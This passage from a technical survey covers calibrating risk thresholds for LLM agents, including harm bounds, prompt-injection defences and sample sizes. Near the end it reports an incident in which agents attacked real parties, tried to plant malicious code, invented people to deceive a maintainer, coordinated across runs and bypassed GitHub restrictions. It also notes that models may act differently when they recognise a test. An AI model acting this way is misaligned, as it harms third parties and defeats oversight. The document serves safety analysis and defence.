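"Anytime" here refers to repeated recalibration and doesn't cover drift. The main theorem assumes that all runs are independent draws from one distribution. A second theorem allows deployment to differ from calibration if the developer knows how much more or less common each kind of case has become. If deletions made up 10% of calibration runs and now make up 20%, and nothing else has changed, each deletion gets a weight of 2 and every other run a weight of 8/9. Reweighting can't work for a kind of task that never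 appeared in calibration. Hultberg and colleagues leave to future work the cases where the weights are wrong or the model changes during use.

### Releasing answers only after enough evidence

Khosravi and Huo's own method, Conformal Selective Acting, is meant for models that keep learning during use. Their example is a hospital that updates a medical model every week and has agreed that at most 5% of released answers may fail a rule-based check of dosages, contraindications and citations. The limit applies to this hospital at every moment, so meeting it on average over many hospitals or a whole year would not be enough.

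The program considers 15 possible confidence thresholds and keeps an account for each, like the one in ToolChain-CRC's alarm except that it grows with successes instead of failures. Whenever a threshold would have released an answer, the program multiplies that threshold's account by

- 1 + λα if the answer passes the check;
- 1 − λ(1−α) if it fails.

Here λ is the size of the bet, which the program sets from earlier results. A threshold's account is unlikely ever to grow large if its true failure rate is at or above the budget α, so a large account is evidence that the threshold is safe. The program uses the most permissive threshold whose account has grown large enough, and releases nothing if no account has.

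Strict budgets require a lot of evidence. With δ = 5%, an account has to reach about 490. Under the published betting rule, reaching that level takes just over 100 passes in a row with a 20% budget, but more than 2,200 with the hospital's 5% budget.

Under the theorem, with probability at least 1−2δ, the failure rate among released answers stays below α plus two allowances at all times. One allowance is for drift, which the developer has to bound, and the other shrinks as the number of released answers grows. The theorem doesn't specify two constants in the second allowance. If both were 1 and δ were 5%, that allowance would be 26 percentage points after 100 released answers and 2.4 points after 10,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest at the start, which is when the hospital fears a cluster of failures. The proof also assumes that the model changes only between rounds and that a stricter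 threshold never has a higher failure rate.

The measured results were better than this bound.

| Test | Streams | Streams that ever exceeded the budget | Answers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight sets of specialist questions | 480 | 0 | 53% on average, at the main budgets |
| Five models updated during the test | 100 | 0 | at least 50% in every setting |
| Sixteen reorderings to simulate change | 160 | 0 | none in 9 of the 16 settings |

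The last row contradicts the abstract's claim that in every setting the method avoids refusing everything. Refusing is the right response to too little evidence, but it leaves the hospital without a working assistant. Khosravi and Huo also used much looser budgets than the hospital's, at 20% for medical questions in the main test and 15% to 40% for the models that changed during use.

The method also needs a reliable check on every answer, including those it withholds. It is useful only if the result of that check comes too late to block the answer, because if the hospital can check the dosage immediately, it can withhold every answer that fails.

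### Training the model and threshold together

A threshold calibrated after training can fit the model poorly. Training a model to pick the single best choice tends to make its confidence extreme, which makes a threshold hard to set. The threshold then leads the agent into situations that were rare in training. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) therefore adjusts the model and the threshold together.

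The agent answers questions with a small Llama model and the more expensive GPT-4o. In each of up to four rounds, the small model answers, and GPT-4o judges the answer and offers a correction. A controller then assigns a probability to each of three options, which are accepting the small model's answer, accepting GPT-4o's answer and running another round. Every option with a probability above the threshold enters the set, and the agent follows all of them, which yields at most eight answers. Training alternates between improving the controller at the current threshold and adjusting the threshold according to whether the last set was correct.

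The table gives the coverage and the total cost in cents for 200 test questions, with a 90% coverage target. For the two baselines, the researchers trained the controller and then fitted a threshold to it.

| Questions and small model | Joint training | Threshold from held-out data | Threshold adjusted online |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama 2 7B | 6.6 (90.2%) | 7.8 (90.5%) | 7.5 (89.7%) |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 7.1 (90.1%) | 8.0 (93.2%) | 8.8 (87.5%) |
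| MMLU, Llama 2 7B | 7.9 (92.0%) | 22.3 (90.2%) | 19.1 (90.1%) |
| MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.8 (90.1%) | 12.1 (91.7%) | 11.8 (87.8%) |

Joint training used the fewest resources in all four settings. With 200 questions, the coverage figures have a standard error of about two percentage points, so most of the differences between them may be due to chance. Coverage is also measured leniently, as it is for MiCP, because a set counts as correct if none of the available answers was right.

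Calibration is still needed after joint training. If the questions are independent draws from one source and the controller converges, coverage approaches the target. To avoid relying on convergence, Si and colleagues freeze the finished controller and calibrate it once more on 200 held-out questions. A developer who keeps training after deployment has to repeat this step after each update or accept coverage that holds only as a long-run average.

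### When others react to the agent

In a shared environment, other agents can respond when calibration makes one agent more cautious. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) simulates vehicles that predict each other's movements and keep a safety margin based on past prediction errors. A vehicle with a larger margin drives differently and the others react, so the old prediction errors no longer apply.

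The proposed remedy is to drive with the current margin, record new trajectories, recalibrate and repeat. To prevent abrupt changes, each new margin is a weighted average of the old margin and the newly calibrated one. The margin settles if the changes shrink from round to round. For example, if driving with a margin of q metres leads to a newly calibrated margin of 0.4 + 0.5q, then starting from zero without averaging gives 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and so on, approaching 0.8 metres. At 0.8 metres, the calibration data come from the same behaviour as the deployment. If each extra metre instead added more than a metre to the next margin, the margins would grow without limit.

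Binny and Dixit compared one round of calibration on 1,000 trajectories with four rounds on 250 each. A miss is a prediction whose error exceeds the margin, and success means reaching the goal in time without a collision.

| Method | Misses, two vehicles (target 15%) | Success, two vehicles | Misses, three vehicles (target 10%) | Success, three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calibration | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
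| Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

A single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles and far too permissive with three, so a developer can't assume that such reactions will keep the miss rate below the target. Repeated calibration brought the miss rate close to the target, but it was still slightly above with three vehicles. When the researchers ran more rounds without retraining, the margins started to change again. The miss rates pool predictions across vehicles and look-ahead times, so the share of trajectories with at least one miss may be higher.

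The same loop could work for the office assistant. The developer would use one threshold for a few weeks, label a fresh sample of runs, recalibrate, and repeat these steps until the threshold stops changing.

### Attackers, recognised tests and linked runs

Attackers choose their inputs rather than drawing them at random from a distribution the developer could sample. If attackers control 1% of episodes, the overall error rate rises by at most one percentage point, but every episode they attack may fail, and they choose which episodes to attack.

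Online adjustment can help an attacker. With a 10% target error rate and a step size of 0.05, each success lowers the threshold by 0.005. An attacker who sends 100 easy requests can lower it from 0.80 to 0.30, which raises the confidence an action needs to enter the set from 0.20 to 0.70. An assistant that would have asked about a rival action with a confidence of 0.25 now acts without asking. Limits on what the agent may do, such as a ban on sending money to new accounts, still apply when the score fails because they don't depend on it.

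Capable agents can also undermine the calibration data. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during calibration than in use, in which case even a large calibration set does not represent its behaviour after deployment. METR's August 2026 report describes agents that were supposed to be isolated but communicated with one another, so their runs were not independent.

### What to log and when to recalibrate

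For each episode, the developer should record the versions of the model, prompt, tools and threshold, along with every prediction set and its scores. The log should also show when the agent asked a person and what the person answered. Li recommends watching the average set size and the share of sets with exactly one answer, because neither requires labels. Running a fixed list of reference requests every day helps to identify what changed. If their scores change, the model, the prompt or a tool has probably changed. If their scores stay the same while sets for live requests grow or become empty, the tasks have probably changed.

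Confident errors don't show up in these figures, so a person also has to check a random sample of episodes, including those where the agent acted alone and nothing seemed wrong. Suppose the target error rate is 5%, and the developer checks 100 episodes and raises an alarm at ten or more errors. The alarm will go off 3% of the time if the true rate is still 5%, but only 55% of the time if it has doubled to 10%. Checking 300 episodes and raising the alarm at 23 or more errors increases the detection rate to about 93%, with a similar rate of false alarms.

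Repeating the smaller check every week for a year would give a 77% chance of at least one false alarm. An account like the one in ToolChain-CRC's alarm, updated after each checked episode, avoids this buildup because its limit on false alarms covers the whole year.

The developer should recalibrate before releasing any change to the model, the prompt, the tools or the way the agent asks questions. The developer should also recalibrate whenever an audit or a lasting change in set sizes suggests that the tasks have shifted. The calibration runs must come from the new version in its new conditions. If the old version still works, the owner can keep using it during these runs. If the tasks have changed, the old threshold no longer has a guarantee, and the agent should ask a person before each irreversible action until the new threshold is ready.

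## Deciding whether the calibrated event bounds harm

A conformal guarantee limits how often one defined event happens, such as a prediction set omitting the correct action. An agent's owner worries about different events, such as a payment to the wrong account or the deletion of a file's only copy. Many errors do little harm. An assistant that files a contract in the wrong folder, for example, may only waste a few minutes. Harm can also occur when the prediction set includes the correct action. To find out whether a guarantee limits harm, a developer has to trace how the calibrated event leads to the harmful one.

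### From coverage to harm

The procedure has four steps.

1. Define the harm precisely enough that a person can judge from an episode's record whether it happened. That recorded judgement is the harm label. "The assistant does something bad" is too vague, but "an email reaches somebody the owner did not intend" will do.
2. Write out the calibrated event with its unit, for example "in at least 95% of episodes, the prediction sets contain the correct action at every step". If the guarantee covers single steps or claims, convert it to episodes or recalibrate on whole episodes.
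3. List every way the harm could happen while the calibrated event holds, and measure how often each one occurs per episode.
4. Add the rates. If one of them is unknown, there is no bound on harm, and the developer should report the guarantee as a coverage guarantee only.

The list in step 3 usually contains the same few items. The person the agent asks may pick the wrong option. The right action may fail in execution, as with the kitchen robot that chose correctly in 87% of trials but completed only 76%. A labeller may mark a harmful action as correct. The action may also have a side effect that nobody considered, as when a filter leaves only correct claims but deletes a true warning.

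The last two belong together as the label gap. It consists of episodes in which the agent takes only actions labelled correct, all of them work as intended, and harm still results. Then

P(harm) ≤ P(miscoverage) + P(helper error) + P(execution failure) + P(label gap).

If an episode contains no miscoverage, no helper error and no execution failure, the agent took only actions labelled correct and they worked as intended. Any harm in that episode therefore comes from the label gap. By the union bound, the probability of harm is at most the sum of the probabilities of miscoverage, helper error, execution failure and harm from the label gap.

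Here is the sum for an office assistant that manages contracts with suppliers. The rates are invented.

| Route to harm | Example | Limit per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoverage | The set omits "renew", and the assistant cancels the contract | 5% |
| Helper error | The assistant asks which caterer to cancel, and the owner picks the wrong one | 2% |
| Execution failure | The notice is right, but the mail program sends it to the wrong company | 4% |
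| Label gap | The labeller marked "cancel" as correct but overlooked a penalty clause | 1% |

The assistant therefore causes harm in at most 12% of episodes. If conditions have changed since the measurements, the developer must add the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new episodes to this bound. Assuming that the four events are independent would lower the bound only to 11.5%.

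Each rate has to be per episode. A helper error rate of 2% could come from two questions per episode, each with a 1% chance of a wrong answer, and an execution failure rate of 4% could come from 40 tool calls, each with a 0.1% chance of failing. The rates also have to be upper confidence limits. For example, to be 99% sure that the label gap is at most 1%, a developer would have to carry out the labelled plans in 459 episodes without seeing any harm. If each of the four limits holds with 99% confidence, their sum holds with at least 96% confidence.

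Stricter calibration reduces only one of the four terms. Cutting miscoverage from 5% to 1% lowers the bound to 8%. The bound falls less if the assistant then asks more questions and receives more wrong answers.

The true rate may be far below 12% because many misses are harmless. A developer can measure this in a test environment by letting the agent continue after a miss. Suppose 20 of 400 runs contain a miss and two of those 20 end in harm. With 95% confidence, at most 28% of misses cause harm, so miscoverage contributes at most 1.4 percentage points instead of 5.

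If the developer has harm labels for complete runs, they can also bound the harm rate directly, without the sum. If five of the 400 runs ended in harm, an ordinary binomial bound gives 95% confidence that the harm rate is at most about 2.6%. The sum is still useful when different companies supply the parts, because it shows which part contributes most and which rate to measure again after a change.

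Sometimes the developer has to stop at step 4. For example, a company that buys a filter for contract summaries may not know how often the assistant makes a harmful decision after reading an accurate summary. Even a complete sum covers only the harm in the definition. If harm is defined only as sending an email to the wrong person, the bound doesn't cover rude emails.

### Calibrating on harm labels

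Calibrating on harm labels instead of correct answers removes some of these terms. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model called the Guardian gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the user's goal, the current screen and the action itself. If the score is at or below a threshold, the phone executes the action. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to abort, ask the user to confirm or make the agent think again.

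CORA labels an action harmful if it would violate the user's goal or materially advance an unsafe outcome, such as exposing private data. It sets the threshold as ToolChain-CRC does, but for single actions instead of complete runs. The loss is 1 for an action that is both harmful and executed. With 1,075 calibration actions and a 5% target, the rule allows at most 52 such actions.

The rule bounds harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions. Feng and colleagues write that a 1% budget keeps harm to 1% of autonomous actions, but the rule doesn't guarantee this. If the phone executes only 20% of proposed actions, a 1% bound allows up to 5% of the executed ones to be harmful.

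Over an episode of 50 steps, a 1% bound per step allows 0.5 harmful executed actions on average, so up to half of all episodes could cause harm. Even this limit assumes that the 1% bound holds in real episodes, whose steps are not exchangeable. Feng and colleagues keep steps from the same task together when they split their data, but that only stops near-copies from appearing in both the calibration and test sets.

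A developer could bound harm per episode by scoring each calibration run by the lowest risk score of any harmful action in it. The run counts as a failure at any threshold that would let that action through. As with whole plans, the argument applies up to the first harmful action, provided that a person reviews every action the threshold stops, approving the harmless ones and replacing the harmful ones in the same way as in calibration.

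Labelling single steps can also miss harm that results from several steps that each look harmless. Annotators see only the goal, the current screen and the proposed action, so that knowledge of later events can't influence the label. Suppose an agent shares a folder with a supplier and saves the payroll file in it a week later. The supplier can now open the payroll file, but annotators would label both steps harmless if the screen didn't show who has access to the folder.

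### What Phone-Harm measured

Feng and colleagues tested CORA on their own benchmark, Phone-Harm, which has 150 harmful tasks and 150 harmless ones. The harmful tasks are split equally among harmful requests, attacks through on-screen text such as pop-ups, and ordinary requests that an agent could get dangerously wrong. The table covers the harmful tasks. AutoGLM is a phone agent from the Chinese company Z.ai.

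| Agent | Steps both harmful and executed | Steps executed | Harmful share of executed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, unguarded | 0.40% | 37.50% | 0.34% |
| AutoGLM, unguarded | 3.58% | 44.44% | 6.42% |
| AutoGLM with hand-written rules | 24.37% | 47.47% | 22.59% |
| AutoGLM with a model as critic | 4.30% | 46.46% | 7.97% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 79.80% | 5.34% |

CORA did slightly worse than AutoGLM without a guard on the measure that CORA calibrates, with a rate of 2.19% over all 300 tasks compared with 1.79% for AutoGLM. CORA's advantage is that it executed many more steps, and a smaller share of them was harmful. Feng and colleagues call the share of executed steps the "goal achievement rate", although it doesn't measure whether the agent achieved its goal.

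The last column is unreliable. The harmful share of executed steps can't be lower than the share of all steps that are both harmful and executed, yet it is lower for GPT-5 mini and for the hand-written rules.

The labels may also understate harm. A language model judged the steps, and for two of the three kinds of harmful task it was instructed to answer "not harmful" when the evidence was insufficient. The guarantee doesn't apply to these results anyway, because the benchmark's tasks don't come from the same source as the calibration data.

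Two other tests come closer to the conditions of the theorem. With a 5% target and 1,075 held-out actions, the calibrated threshold led to 2.42% harmful executed actions, and the phone executed 89.95% of all actions. When the Diagnostician was tested at the same threshold, the harm rate was 5.67%, above the target, and the phone executed 93.30%. On 1,075 actions, that is 36 more executed actions and 35 more harmful ones. If both tests used the same actions, the Diagnostician released 36 actions that the threshold had stopped, and nearly all of them were harmful. Calibration had counted every stopped action as harmless, so, as with retries, the calibration runs have to include what happens after an action is stopped.

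### A safety theorem for driving

*SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025) uses language models to plan a car's path, and presents a theorem that the final path is safe with probability at least 1−α. One model writes four possible paths for the next three seconds, and another scores them as lettered options, as in KnowNo. If the prediction set contains one path, the car takes it. If it contains several similar paths, the car takes the one with the fewest predicted collisions. If the paths differ too much, a person takes over.

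The calibrated event is that the set contains the path a human driver took in the recorded data. The proof of safety also relies on the assumptions that all recorded paths are safe, that similar paths are equally safe, and that the person who takes over always acts safely. These assumptions set the label gap and helper error to zero, although neither is measured.

The theorem also needs a safe path among the four options. When the researchers tested coverage, they added the recorded path to the options, which is impossible on the road. Even then, coverage was 3 to 13 percentage points below its targets. The similarity check is also questionable because it compares the paths as text, and a dangerous path may differ from a safe one by only a few digits. At the cut-off used in the main tests, the system never called on a person.

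The measured collision rate was low. On recorded city traffic, the planned paths collided with something 0.13% of the time, compared with 0.44% for an earlier planner called GPT-Driver. But the guarantee can't explain this result. According to the appendix, the error target was 50%, so the theorem promised only that half of the paths would be safe. (The main text gives the target as 30%.)

The appendix also shows that choosing the path with the fewest predicted collisions did help. At the 50% target, it led to collisions 0.13% of the time, compared with 0.37% for choosing at random from the prediction set and 0.41% for choosing the path the model was most confident in. The model's confidence that a path was the right answer was thus a poor guide to whether it was safe.

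A low collision rate for short plans can also add up over a whole drive. Over the full three seconds, the collision rate was 0.24%. A ten-minute drive consists of 200 three-second plans, and if collisions were independent, 38% of these drives would include a collision. This isn't a forecast for real traffic, because the recorded cars couldn't react and the planner couldn't correct itself between plans.

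### Separate budgets for recipients, accounts and passwords

When an agent calls a tool, it fills in several arguments, such as the recipient, subject and text of an email. Text from a web page may reasonably influence what the email says but should never decide who receives it. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) therefore sorts arguments into roles, including targets (recipients and accounts), credentials, commands and content, and uses conformal risk control to calibrate a threshold for each role.

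An argument counts as violated if untrusted text changed its value against the user's intent. The loss is 1 if the system lets a violated argument through. If an argument's score is above its role's threshold, the system restores a trusted value if it has one, and otherwise refuses or asks a person.

A single budget for all arguments can hide serious failures. About 12% of arguments in the test data were targets, or about 120 in every 1,000. A 1% budget allows ten violations per 1,000 arguments, and if all ten affect targets, the violation rate for targets is about 8%. If a role makes up a share p of all arguments, an overall budget of α allows a violation rate of up to α/p in that role. On one benchmark, a system with a 10% overall budget had a violation rate of only 2.9% but let through every target that an attack had changed.

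Setting a separate budget for each role requires enough examples of that role. Each model had 145 to 531 target arguments for calibration, which is enough for a 1% budget. Credentials were much rarer, with only about 91 examples across all six models. Certifying a 1% violation rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 examples without a violation, so about 91 examples can certify only a rate of about 3%. Rahman and colleagues pool credentials with targets and commands, but the guarantee applies only to the pool as a whole. If credentials made up 5% of the pool, a 1% budget for the pool would allow a violation rate of up to 20% for credentials.

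The tests replayed recorded runs of six models under attack. An attack succeeded if it changed at least one high-risk argument in the episode. The hard-rule systems are simplified imitations of published ones.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | Harmless arguments blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Hard rule that blocks whole calls | 1.0% | 22.0% | 44.8% |
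| Hard rule for single arguments | 2.1% | 27.2% | 6.6% |
| One calibrated budget | 6.0% | 27.4% | 16.4% |
| Separate calibrated budgets | 0.0% | 9.9% | 30.6% |

Separate budgets stopped every attack but prevented most of the useful work. Restoring trusted values instead of rejecting calls raised task completion to 25.2%, still below the 32.3% for the hard rule on single arguments. Comparing separate budgets with a single calibrated budget is not quite fair, because the single budget was 10% and the separate budgets were 1% or 2%.

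Most of the benefit came from separating the roles. When the researchers applied the thresholds unchanged to new models and attacks, fixed thresholds for each role stayed within budget as reliably as calibrated ones. Calibration helped once they recalibrated on the new data. The calibrated thresholds then met the budget 97.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the fixed ones.

How much the guarantee protects against attacks also depends on how common they are. Attacks affected 85% to 94% of the target arguments in these tests, but they may affect only 1% in an ordinary office. A 1% budget would then hold even if every attack succeeded. Rahman and colleagues offer a version that calibrates only on attacked arguments and so bounds the success rate of attacks, if future attacks resemble those used for calibration. Neither version covers the choice of tool, the order of calls or actions the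 agent leaves out.

### How many episodes rare harm requires

A 12% bound may be acceptable for misfiled contracts but not for emptied bank accounts. If n independent episodes pass without harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the harm rate is about 3/n. A 0.1% bound needs about 3,000 harmless episodes, and a 0.01% bound needs about 30,000. If one episode ends in harm, the 0.1% bound needs about 4,700 episodes in total.

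An assistant that completes 100 episodes a day would take a month to reach 3,000 and ten months to reach 30,000. The count starts again whenever the developer changes the model or its tools. Even a 0.1% rate of harmful episodes may be too high, because it allows ten in a month of 10,000 episodes.

Average losses can also hide rare disasters. Suppose one assistant makes a €10 mistake in every episode, and another makes only a €100,000 mistake, once in 10,000 episodes. Both cost €10 per episode on average. In a test of 400 episodes, the second assistant has a 96% chance of making no mistakes.

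Conformal risk control offers some protection because its rule counts the unseen case as the largest possible loss. With 400 calibration episodes and losses of up to €100,000, this alone adds €249 per episode, so no setting can meet a €10 target. Meeting it would take at least 9,999 episodes. The protection disappears if the developer sets the largest possible loss too low.

Even a valid bound on the average permits the €100,000 loss if it is rare enough. An owner who couldn't survive such a loss needs a separate limit on how often it happens, just as credentials need their own budget. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, similarly warn that when a model's predictions are combined with measurements, an estimate of the model's average error hides large, rare errors.

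### Nineteen actions in ten runs

These sample sizes assume independent episodes, but real incidents can be strongly linked. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on a hacking challenge. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Its August *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it.

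| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 19 actions occurred in 10 runs, but would have affected about 18 if they had been distributed at random. This clustering makes the choice of unit important. If each run had 100 steps, 0.16% of steps would be unsanctioned, but 8.2% of runs contain at least one such step. The average over models is also misleading, since the rate was 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

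Even the ten runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, most of them from one sustained effort by a single agent. Binomial bounds therefore don't apply, whether one counts actions or runs. The rates don't describe ordinary use either, because the filters were off and some task instructions were faulty.

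The 44 runs without an incident prove little. Even if the runs were independent and the five models had the same incident rate, that rate could be as high as 6.6% at 95% confidence. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reported on simulated versions of the test. Problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other providers showed similar ones.

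The follow-up also suggests that a risk score based on the agent's reasoning during a run could be low for a very harmful action. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Calibration can correct such risk scores only if the calibration runs contain enough of these cases with correct harm labels.

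### Statistical bounds and independent verification

The alternative to a statistical bound is a mechanism that blocks forbidden actions whatever the model proposes. Samani and Atkeson describe three kinds: validators that check a plan before use, filters that change an action as the system executes it, and monitors that hand control to a backup when the system nears a violation.

A puzzle about rearranging blocks illustrates the difference. GPT-4 wrote valid plans for only 40 of 100 problems. A program that checks each plan against the puzzle's rules would still let a robot execute only valid plans. When GPT-4 checked the plans itself, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones.

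A correct mechanism needs no calibration data or exchangeability, and it works on the first episode as well as the thousandth. It still works after a model update, against an attacker who chooses the inputs, and in episodes of any length, because it checks every action. An office could collect 30,000 harmless episodes to show that its assistant rarely pays strangers, or it could have the bank reject payments to any account that isn't on an approved list. When the harm is grave and a program can recognise it, the case for a mechanism is very strong, and much stronger than the case for a statistical bound. The AISI incident also supports using a mechanism, since in several cases human vigilance, not a technical barrier, made the difference between failure and success.

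But a program can check only what somebody has written down as a rule. It can verify that a recipient is on the approved list, but not that the owner meant the caterer rather than the cleaner. Many requirements can't be written as rules, and for others a full check is impractical. Statistical calibration needs only people who can recognise a bad outcome, so it can cover failures that nobody knows how to specify. It also produces a number that others can test against new episodes, whereas an error in a verifier's rules or its model of the world may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. A filter blocks only violations that its model can predict, and a monitor must act early enough for the backup to help.

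Hard rules can also block harmless work. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, the rule that blocked whole calls interfered with 44.8% of harmless arguments. A calibrated threshold lets the owner accept a small stated risk in exchange for more completed work, which is reasonable when the possible harm is a misfiled contract.

Verification is therefore best justified when harm is severe and easy to define, and statistical bounds when it is hard to know what somebody wants. The same assistant often faces both situations. Suppose its file system deletes a folder only after confirming that a complete copy exists on a drive the assistant can't change. If this check works, deletion can't permanently lose a file, even after a miss, a mistaken label or a wrong answer from the owner. The 12% bound then applies to the remaining harm, such as deleting a folder that somebody has to restore.

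The check has to be outside the agent's control. In the AISI test, an agent used an anonymity network to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. If the assistant can edit the list of approved accounts or overwrite the backup, the protection again depends on how often it chooses the right action.
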